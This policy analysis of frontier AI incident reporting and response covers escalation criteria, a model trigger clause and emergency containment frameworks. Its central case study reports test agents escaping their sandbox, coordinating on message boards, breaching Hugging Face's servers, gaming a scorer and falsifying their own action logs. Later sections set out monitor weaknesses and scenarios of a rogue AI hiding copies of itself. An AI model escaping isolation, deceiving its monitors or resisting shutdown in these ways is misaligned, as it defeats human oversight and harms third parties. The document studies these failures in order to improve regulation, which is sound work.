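
They left out the intent behind an incident because investigators rarely know it early on. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

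Each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A discarded incident may still be serious for the country where it happened. For each case, the team asked which criterion would have decided the outcome and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

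| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A hacking group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualized images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
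| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities after its systems flagged a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
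| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data, and ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on distinct, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the spying campaign. The results for the Grok images and the ChatGPT users are less certain. The team escalated both after grouping many small harms together, but on the detailed severity scale both scored level 3 in several categories and neither reached level 4 in any. The scale had no way of combining scores across categories. Another assessor could reasonably have given a lower outcome.

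Two of the discarded cases also show what a strict test of causation can miss. In the school shooting, AI did not cause the harm, but the developer allegedly had a warning it could have passed on. In the ricin case, nobody had established whether AI helped. An early-warning office could keep such a case open for a fixed period, since evidence of AI's role may emerge only when investigators examine the suspects' computers.

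Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every type of risk. Most of them are also prominent cases, so the sample cannot show how many trivial incidents the criteria would escalate by mistake.

### Four faults, and remedies from health and finance

The first fault is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may detect the theft of its model weights but cannot see what the thief does next, while a hospital treating the eventual victims knows nothing about the theft, so neither can connect the two events. California's reporting duty makes this problem worse by requiring death or bodily injury. The broader definition quoted by Gomez and colleagues, which also counts property damage from stolen weights, comes from the state's whistleblower provisions.

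The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain diseases automatically. A single case of smallpox or a new type of influenza in humans is enough. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI event the same way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the result. The theft of a model's weights meets all three conditions if the model is dangerous enough.

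A rule that judges each incident separately can also miss harm that adds up across many incidents. One fake image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them might score 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures in finance, makes firms add up incidents with the same root cause. If a faulty payment program causes 40 losses of €30,000 each, no single loss exceeds DORA's €100,000 threshold, but the total of €1.2 million does. The EU's AI code lets developers put several similar serious incidents in one report. This saves paperwork but does not make a series of minor incidents reportable.

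Some reporting criteria are impossible for a developer to test. To report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in its data. California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to test but very high. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA uses several lower thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. Using several measures makes a firm less likely to escape reporting by falling just short of one.

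The hardest fault to fix is treating a continuing harm as a single event. The distress among ChatGPT users, for example, has no start or end date. If its existence triggers an alarm, the alarm never stops, but if it doesn't, the authority never learns of a problem that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

Banks face a similar problem with fraud. Some fraud occurs every day, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and finally report sudden spikes, sustained rises and levels above a fixed limit. Agreement needs to come first because developers currently measure different things. OpenAI measures signs of mental health crises, while Anthropic measures conversations that could leave users less able to judge or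 act for themselves, so nobody can yet compare or add up their figures.

This method needs large numbers. If 500,000 people are affected in a normal week and the cases are independent, chance would typically move the figure by only about 700, the square root of 500,000. A rise of 25,000 would be a real change, though perhaps only in how the developer detects cases. If a public database records 20 incidents in a normal year, chance typically moves the figure by four or five, so a rise to 25 is little evidence of a real change. Only the developers have enough data to set reliable baselines for most harms, but a regulator should not let them decide alone what is normal. The regulator also needs the fixed limit, because otherwise a high but steady level of harm would never trigger a report.

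### Broad triggers or narrow ones

The choice between broad and narrow triggers matters most for near misses. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework requires developers to report them. Under the EU code, a developer includes data on near misses only if they are plausibly connected to a serious incident, so a near miss can stay private if no serious incident follows.

The main objection to broad reporting triggers is that they would overload the office that receives the reports. Suppose ten developers each record 2,000 near misses a year. If an official needs eight hours to review a full report on each, the office needs about 94 people. If developers instead send short standard notices that take five minutes to read, and the office requests full reports on 1,000 of the 20,000, it needs about six. This depends on the notices containing enough detail for officials to judge which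 incidents need a full report.

Developers also have reason to worry about legal exposure, because each report is a written record that a safeguard failed. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a court from using it as evidence. A company that fears lawsuits may look less hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only when a developer assesses a risk, the developer has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They would therefore pair reporting duties with minimum requirements for assessments.

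The risk of leaks is a weaker objection, because a first notice can leave out most technical details and the state laws already keep incident reports confidential. Detailed reports on how agents escape would still be valuable to criminals and rivals, and the more of them an office holds, the more damage a leak could do.

Narrow triggers have a worse problem, because an authority that receives no reports cannot tell whether any incidents occurred that didn't meet the trigger. Under voluntary disclosure, companies that publish their failures attract more criticism than those that stay silent. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most AI hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. These are strong reasons for a legal duty to report with a broad trigger, provided the first report takes little effort.

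Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion and would extend reporting to unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. In their version of staged reporting, the developer sends a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the incident. They would also give the authority power to investigate and to revise the reporting triggers as it learns which reports are useful. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines so that engineers can concentrate on the response. A relaxed deadline is reasonable for the full report, but too late for the first notice if an agent is still active on someone else's computers, because the owner may not know to defend them.

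### A model trigger clause

The following clause is an illustration, and a regulator would need to test its placeholder figures. It would require a notice within 24 hours of a breach like the one in July 2026, while a false tip like the one in Philadelphia would appear in a quarterly count.

> 1. A frontier developer must notify the AI incident office within 24 hours if it has reasonable grounds to believe that one of these events has occurred during development, testing, internal use or public use, whether or not anyone was harmed:
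>    - (a) a person or an AI system has copied a frontier model's weights out of secure storage without permission;
>    - (b) a model has gained unauthorized access to a computer that belongs to someone else;
>    - (c) a model has disabled or evaded a shutdown or monitoring control, outside a test designed to elicit this;
>    - (d) a model has given a user substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
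> 2. The developer must notify the office within 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a model contributed to a death or serious injury, a loss of more than $1 million, harm to more than 10,000 users, or the failure of an essential service for more than 24 hours. Incidents that share a root cause and occur within 90 days count as one.
> 3. Every three months, the developer must report the number and rate of near misses, even if the number is zero, and the rate of each continuing harm listed by the office. It must notify the office within 72 hours if a listed rate stays for two weeks more than 20% above its average for the previous year, or exceeds a limit set by the office.
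> 4. Each period starts when any employee or contractor of the developer has the relevant information, or would have had it if the developer had reviewed its own alarms within one day.
> 5. The first notice must state what happened, when, which model was involved, whether the danger continues and who else may be at risk. The developer must preserve all relevant records and send a full report, including the root cause, within 30 days.
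> 6. Within 24 hours of receiving a notice under paragraph 1, the office must decide whether to warn others or request action, and record its reasons.
> 7. Nobody may use a notice as proof of fault in court. This does not protect the underlying records, or a developer that failed to report.

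## A worked case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Most rules on frontier AI barely covered the attack or did not cover it at all, because it began inside a laboratory, mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and injured nobody.

### How the breach unfolded

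OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards included in the versions customers use. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software it relied on.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

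| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service. Others find it, and a message board develops |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this, and an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alarm sounds. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
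| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
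| 19 July | An alarm leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own research systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen passwords and keys, and realise they are probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had closed the flaws, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. Its timeline of the intrusion runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's alarm went off six days after the last action in that timeline.

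Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. A government could arrange such access for likely victims in advance.

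### What outside investigators learned

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

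Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the models wanted the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the models mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

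Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries that investigators saw were all small tests, but a monitor that relied on such records could miss a real attack.

The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They also acknowledged trying not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

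Their counts are probably about right. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the investigation could not establish what managers knew in May and June.

### Where the chain failed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The team that saw forbidden internet access in late May did not trigger a wider response. On 27 June, responders understood that agents were using a message board but let the test continue. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing within two days, without the leaders in charge realising how much the agents were communicating.

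OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for and did not say how many false alarms the system would raise. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring works well across millions of records, because real signals are rare. The alarm of 27 June shows that detection is not enough if staff can continue after a real alarm.

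| Link in the chain | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | California's law covers frontier models from the start of training. The EU exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but lawyers dispute how far | The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model |
| Risk level | OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at its Critical level | OpenAI tested both models with reduced safeguards |
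| Duty holder | AI laws put the duties on the developer, and other laws put some on victims | OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |
| Warning signs | No law said which alarm obliged OpenAI to pause | Staff saw signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and testing continued or resumed |
| Report | None in California, according to the state. Disputed in the EU | Both companies went public voluntarily, and OpenAI informed EU authorities |
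| Response | The AI laws gave no authority a fixed role in stopping the attack | Hugging Face contained the attack alone. OpenAI stopped the tests after the alarm of 19 July |

Victims can have stricter reporting duties than the developer. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that a company covered by the EU's cybersecurity directive must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, whether a person or an AI caused it. If the target had been a European hospital, it might have had to warn the authorities within a day, while the developer of the agents had no duty to report to them.

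### Was it reportable in California?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Because nobody was hurt, only the law's category for deceptive models could apply, and it has three conditions.

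**Deception of the developer.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The falsified records are evidence that some tried. However, Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were trying to fool the scorer. A court would have to decide whether fooling a developer's scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

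KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the behavior in question. ExploitGym was designed to make models hack the programs they were given, not to make them deceive OpenAI or attack another company.

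**A materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought the event was far removed from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and its agents went from one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The same skill used against a power company could do far more damage. More facts would inform a judgement of how much the incident raised catastrophic risk, but they would not settle it.

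The state's conclusion is defensible, but Snow announced it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. A duty to report would also have made little difference in July. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had 15 days to report it, until 4 August, which was two weeks after it told the public. A notice in late May or June would have been much more useful, but the law plainly did not require one for a message board and some forbidden internet access.

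### Was it reportable in the EU?

Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues that the breach probably fell outside the AI Act. In his view, the testing exemption in Article 2(8) applies because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 55 requires developers of models already on the market to report serious incidents. OpenAI therefore had no clear channel for reporting the breach.

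Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A duty to report exists only if the Act covers at least one of the models, the testing exemption does not apply, and the event counts as a serious incident.

The condition on coverage is easiest to meet for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but OpenAI's technical report records that Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. Küsters's argument does not address this second model. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release does not fit it well. OpenAI could reply that the version with reduced safeguards was a different model. That would depend partly on whether OpenAI tested the same weights that it sold, which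 only OpenAI can easily show.

The Act could also cover the unreleased model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models a company never releases, and the Commission has left that possibility open. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned an isolated test, but its agents reached real systems, and the Act is unclear on whether the plan or the result determines if the exemption applies.

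Whether the event was a "serious incident" depends mostly on facts, such as what was in the five customer datasets that Hugging Face reported were accessed. The breach may have infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights if the datasets held personal data, but the case for serious harm is much weaker if they held only test questions. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but that deadline does not resolve the doubt about how the Act itself defines a serious incident.

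The case that OpenAI had a duty to report is therefore fairly strong on whether the rules covered the breach, but it is uncertain whether the breach was severe enough. The case would be much weaker if the research model had acted alone, even though the attack might have looked the same to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but that doesn't prove it had a duty, since a cautious company may report an event voluntarily. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, after the breach.

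### The German wiki, a separate filing

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months they made roughly 18,000 posts there, using the wiki to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that the Commission received a formal report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

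Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. The report does not settle the dispute over Hugging Face, because the models and the harm may have been different. OpenAI has also not reported incidents consistently. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed the company had sent no formal report on a further incident, known as "RubyGems".

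### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, described in TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

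This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably miss the wiki, where there was no sign of confidential information, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. It would also miss the message board in May, the most useful warning because it came seven weeks before the breach.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving little time to pass it. The mandatory independent testing proposed in the November report to the governor would go further, but the legislature would still have to make it law.

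Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI did not run its monitors on cybersecurity tests, but a yearly audit could easily have come too late. Wiener is also defending his own work. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was still strong.

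The EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would need updating if the testing exemption covered escaped models. Küsters proposes that the Commission instead use guidance or the code of practice to explain how developers must report incidents during testing. He points to aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights. Guidance could arrive sooner than an amendment, but it cannot override the exemption if a court reads the exemption broadly.

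The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed on 30 November that, for now, companies largely decide for themselves what to report and when.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Because these are general laws, Bonta does not need to show that the breach was reportable under SB 53.

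Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI also pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

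Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents under test on more than 80 occasions, but had told the public about only 27 of them. No court has yet tested these figures, and the incidents may vary greatly in severity. If the figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents became known only through a state investigation, which is strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure.

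The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as violations, each defendant would pay about $132,500, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalties would be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The orders probably matter more, but they may take years, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an early report.

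### What an adequate rule would have produced

The model trigger clause, with its 24-hour notice, needs changes to work in this case. It covers models that evade shutdown or monitoring controls, but in May and June the agents were mainly evading isolation, so the clause should cover that too. The 24 hours start when a careful developer would have read its alarms, but a developer that has left its monitors off may have no alarms to read. The clause should therefore require monitoring during every test of dangerous capabilities. It should also adopt OpenAI's practice, introduced after the breach, of requiring staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

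With these changes, the alarm of 27 June would have had the following results.

| Time after the alarm | Under the rule | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | OpenAI pauses the test | Staff let it continue |
| 2 hours | Responders search for similar events and find the observations from May | The leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the message board's importance |
| 24 hours | OpenAI notifies the incident office that agents have evaded isolation | No law clearly required a notice |
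| 48 hours | The office asks OpenAI to keep the test paused until an independent engineer confirms the isolation, and decides whether to warn other laboratories | The agents still controlled the internal service |
| 10 days (7 July) | Testing resumes only if the engineer agrees | OpenAI resumed testing after its own repairs |
| 12 days (9 July) | No agent is running outside its test environment | The intrusion at Hugging Face begins |

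If the engineer had missed the flaw that the agents used next, OpenAI estimates that a monitor would have alerted its staff by 10 July, a day before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff would have paused the test within 30 minutes and should have telephoned Hugging Face within an hour. Hugging Face could then have cancelled the exposed passwords and keys that the agents had found that day. The incident office would have received its notice on 11 July and decided by 12 July whether to warn others.

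By 12 July, the real agents already controlled several groups of Hugging Face's servers. An office that acts within 48 hours is therefore too slow to stop such an attack, though it can help protect the next target. The rule should make the developer itself responsible for pausing and for warning the victim, so that Hugging Face would be warned on 10 July instead of 20 July.

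## Responding to an alarm, at home and across borders

Once an alarm sounds, people have to check whether it is real, contain the danger, remove the cause, restore normal service and review what happened. The most important part of this order is removing the cause before restoring service, because otherwise the incident can start again.

### Five steps of a response

The table suggests a division of work for an agent that has left its test environment.

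| Step | Who acts | On what authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | The developer's duty staff, while the incident office looks for similar reports | Company policy, and the office's right to ask for records | 30 minutes |
| Contain | Whoever controls the computers, such as the developer, cloud company or victim | Ownership or contract. A government needs a legal power to force them | Within the hour |
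| Remove the cause | The developer and the victims, with outside investigators | The same, plus a duty to preserve evidence | Days to weeks |
| Restore | The developer, once an independent engineer agrees | Today mostly the developer's own decision | In stages |
| Review | Investigators who did not run the response | Law, or the developer's invitation | Main facts within 30 days |

The times for the first two steps follow a system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false, or they should pause the activity. Staff rightly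 do not have to prove that the danger is real before they act. In July the agents took most of a day to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers, so a pause within an hour would probably have limited that attack.

To contain an agent, engineers cut its network access, cancel the passwords and keys it may have seen, and freeze its machines without wiping them, so that investigators can still examine the evidence. GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one developer discovers dangerous capabilities in a model, other developers be told and also pause related work. A joint pause makes sense if the danger comes from an ability that several models share. If the cause is one company's faulty network settings, warning the others is nearly as useful and disrupts much less work.

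The July breach also shows the danger of restoring service too early, since the agents regained internet access soon after OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI was more careful after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume.

### A ladder of measures

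An authority whose only option is to shut everything down will hesitate to use it. It therefore needs weaker measures for weaker evidence.

| Measure | Example | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Automated monitors check everything an agent does | Some privacy, and computing power equal to about 20% of what is monitored, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Restricted access | An agent loses its internet connection, or only vetted customers may use it | Legitimate work stops, including work by cyber defenders |
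| A pause in testing or training | The developer freezes one run | Idle chips and a delay that rivals may exploit |
| Suspension of a model | All customers lose access | Companies and hospitals lose a service they rely on |
| Shutdown of computing | A cloud company switches off a data centre | Unrelated customers, such as banks, lose service too |
| Shutdown of networks or power | A government disconnects a region | Possibly deaths, as medical care, food and water supplies fail |

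Engineers can undo the measures near the top of the table within minutes or days. A patient who dies during a power cut stays dead, so the measures at the bottom need much stronger evidence. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much stronger. A measure is worth taking if

chance that the alarm is real × share of the loss it prevents × size of the loss > cost of the measure.

Suppose pausing a test costs $200,000 and would prevent 90% of a $50 million loss. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

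200,000 ÷ (0.9 × 50,000,000) = 0.44%.

Now suppose that shutting down a cloud region costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $20 billion loss. The chance must exceed

2 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 20%.

In the earlier monitoring example, 0.9% of alarms were real when they came from a single check, compared with 45% when two independent checks agreed. An alarm from one check would therefore justify pausing the test, but only an alarm from both would justify shutting down the region.

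The numbers are invented, and real ones would be disputed during an emergency, so officials should agree on rough values beforehand. They should also be free to skip steps, because a measure that would stop nearly all the damage on the first day may stop very little by the third.

### Plans for a loss of control

RAND published several studies in 2025 on responding to an AI that has escaped human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, summarizes them. Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency preparedness framework that emphasizes readiness within organizations and coordination among them. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning is urgent and outlined the institutions it requires.

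Another RAND researcher, Vermeer, examined technical ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide, including shutting down the internet, detonating a device high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using other AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue, while "digital vermin" would compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considered shutting down the entire internet particularly difficult. The AI tools are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it hunts. A government that released one could have two systems to control.

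Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework matches the response to the type of incident. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely for people to intervene, as when trading programs set off a crash. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally works against human control.

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdowns. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected. For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalation. Officials choose progressively stronger measures, with approval from higher levels of government, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

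Three classes of severity determine the scale of either response.

| Class | Scale | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Substantial limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Denial of computing power, network shutdowns, international coordination |
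| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

Distinguishing accidents from adversaries is useful because the wrong response can make things worse. A committee would take too long to stop a five-minute market crash, and a circuit-breaker that resets after ten minutes would be little use against an AI that can wait for the reset.

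Responders may not know which type they face. The July agents started cooperating without anyone planning it, which resembles an accident, but they also deliberately evaded controls. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell the types apart during detection. A sensible default would be to trip the circuit-breaker at once and keep it tripped until investigators have ruled out an adversary.

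He also suggests that officials use a class of containment once the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the containment would cause. That threshold is too low when officials are unsure whether the alarm is real. If the alarm has a 20% chance of being real and containment would prevent half the loss, the loss must be at least ten times the damage from containment to justify using it.

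### Why containment might fail

Collateral damage is the most serious objection to the strongest measures. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures could affect billions of people, and he would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. They would need very reliable verification, which he concedes may be impossible to get quickly. Leaders might reasonably refuse to cause a disaster to prevent one that might never happen.

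His answer is to make shutdowns less harmful by stockpiling food and medicine and arranging backup power in advance. Leaders would then be more willing to act, and an AI planning to take control would have to treat the threat of a shutdown as credible. He calls this more politically feasible than slowing AI development. But he also writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, which suggests that the politics are harder than he hopes. The same preparations would help after a severe cyberattack or solar storm, so a government could justify them without settling the argument about AI.

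Withdrawing an open-weight model does little once people have downloaded it. An authority can ask hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but copies on private computers remain. Warning likely targets and repairing the software flaws the model exploits are better uses of the first few days.

An escaped AI could create the same problem by hiding copies of itself. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, it divides its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program that reassembles it when the news suggests governments are relaxing their controls. The AI would need to plan far ahead and have access to many devices, and it would run very slowly once reassembled. Still, the scenario is a good reason to restore networks gradually and to restart computers in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnosis.

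Some incidents may also be too fast for people. If an agent's copies doubled every hour and it found enough computers, there would be two after the hour that OpenAI's procedure allows and almost 17 million after a day. Only an automatic measure or a very quick human one would work. But an attacker could trigger an automatic shutdown to disable a hospital's systems. Automation is therefore best for narrow, reversible measures, such as cutting one agent's internet access.

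Finally, responders must still control the infrastructure they intend to shut down. Gruetzemacher recommends physical switches at power stations that no software can bypass, and robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorization. Governments would have to require these features in advance, because nobody can install them during an emergency.

### What regulators can order today

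The EU has the clearest powers over general-purpose models. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office under four articles of the AI Act, as 高 reports.

| Article of the AI Act | Power over the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
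| 101 | Impose fines, including for ignoring a request under Article 93 |

These powers suit a model on sale whose dangers emerge over weeks, but they are less useful in the first hours after an agent escapes. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and evaluations take time. Withdrawal also applies only to the EU market, so a developer could remove a model from Europe and continue training it in California.

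The AI Office also has to find out about an incident before it can use any of its powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post and urged the office to be more active.

US state laws on frontier AI do not let an agency order a developer to pause training or withdraw a model. If a developer in California reported an escaped agent and refused to stop its tests, the state's emergency office could warn others but not order a halt. The attorney general could ask a judge for a temporary order under general law. A judge can grant one within days, but would first need evidence that the state may not have.

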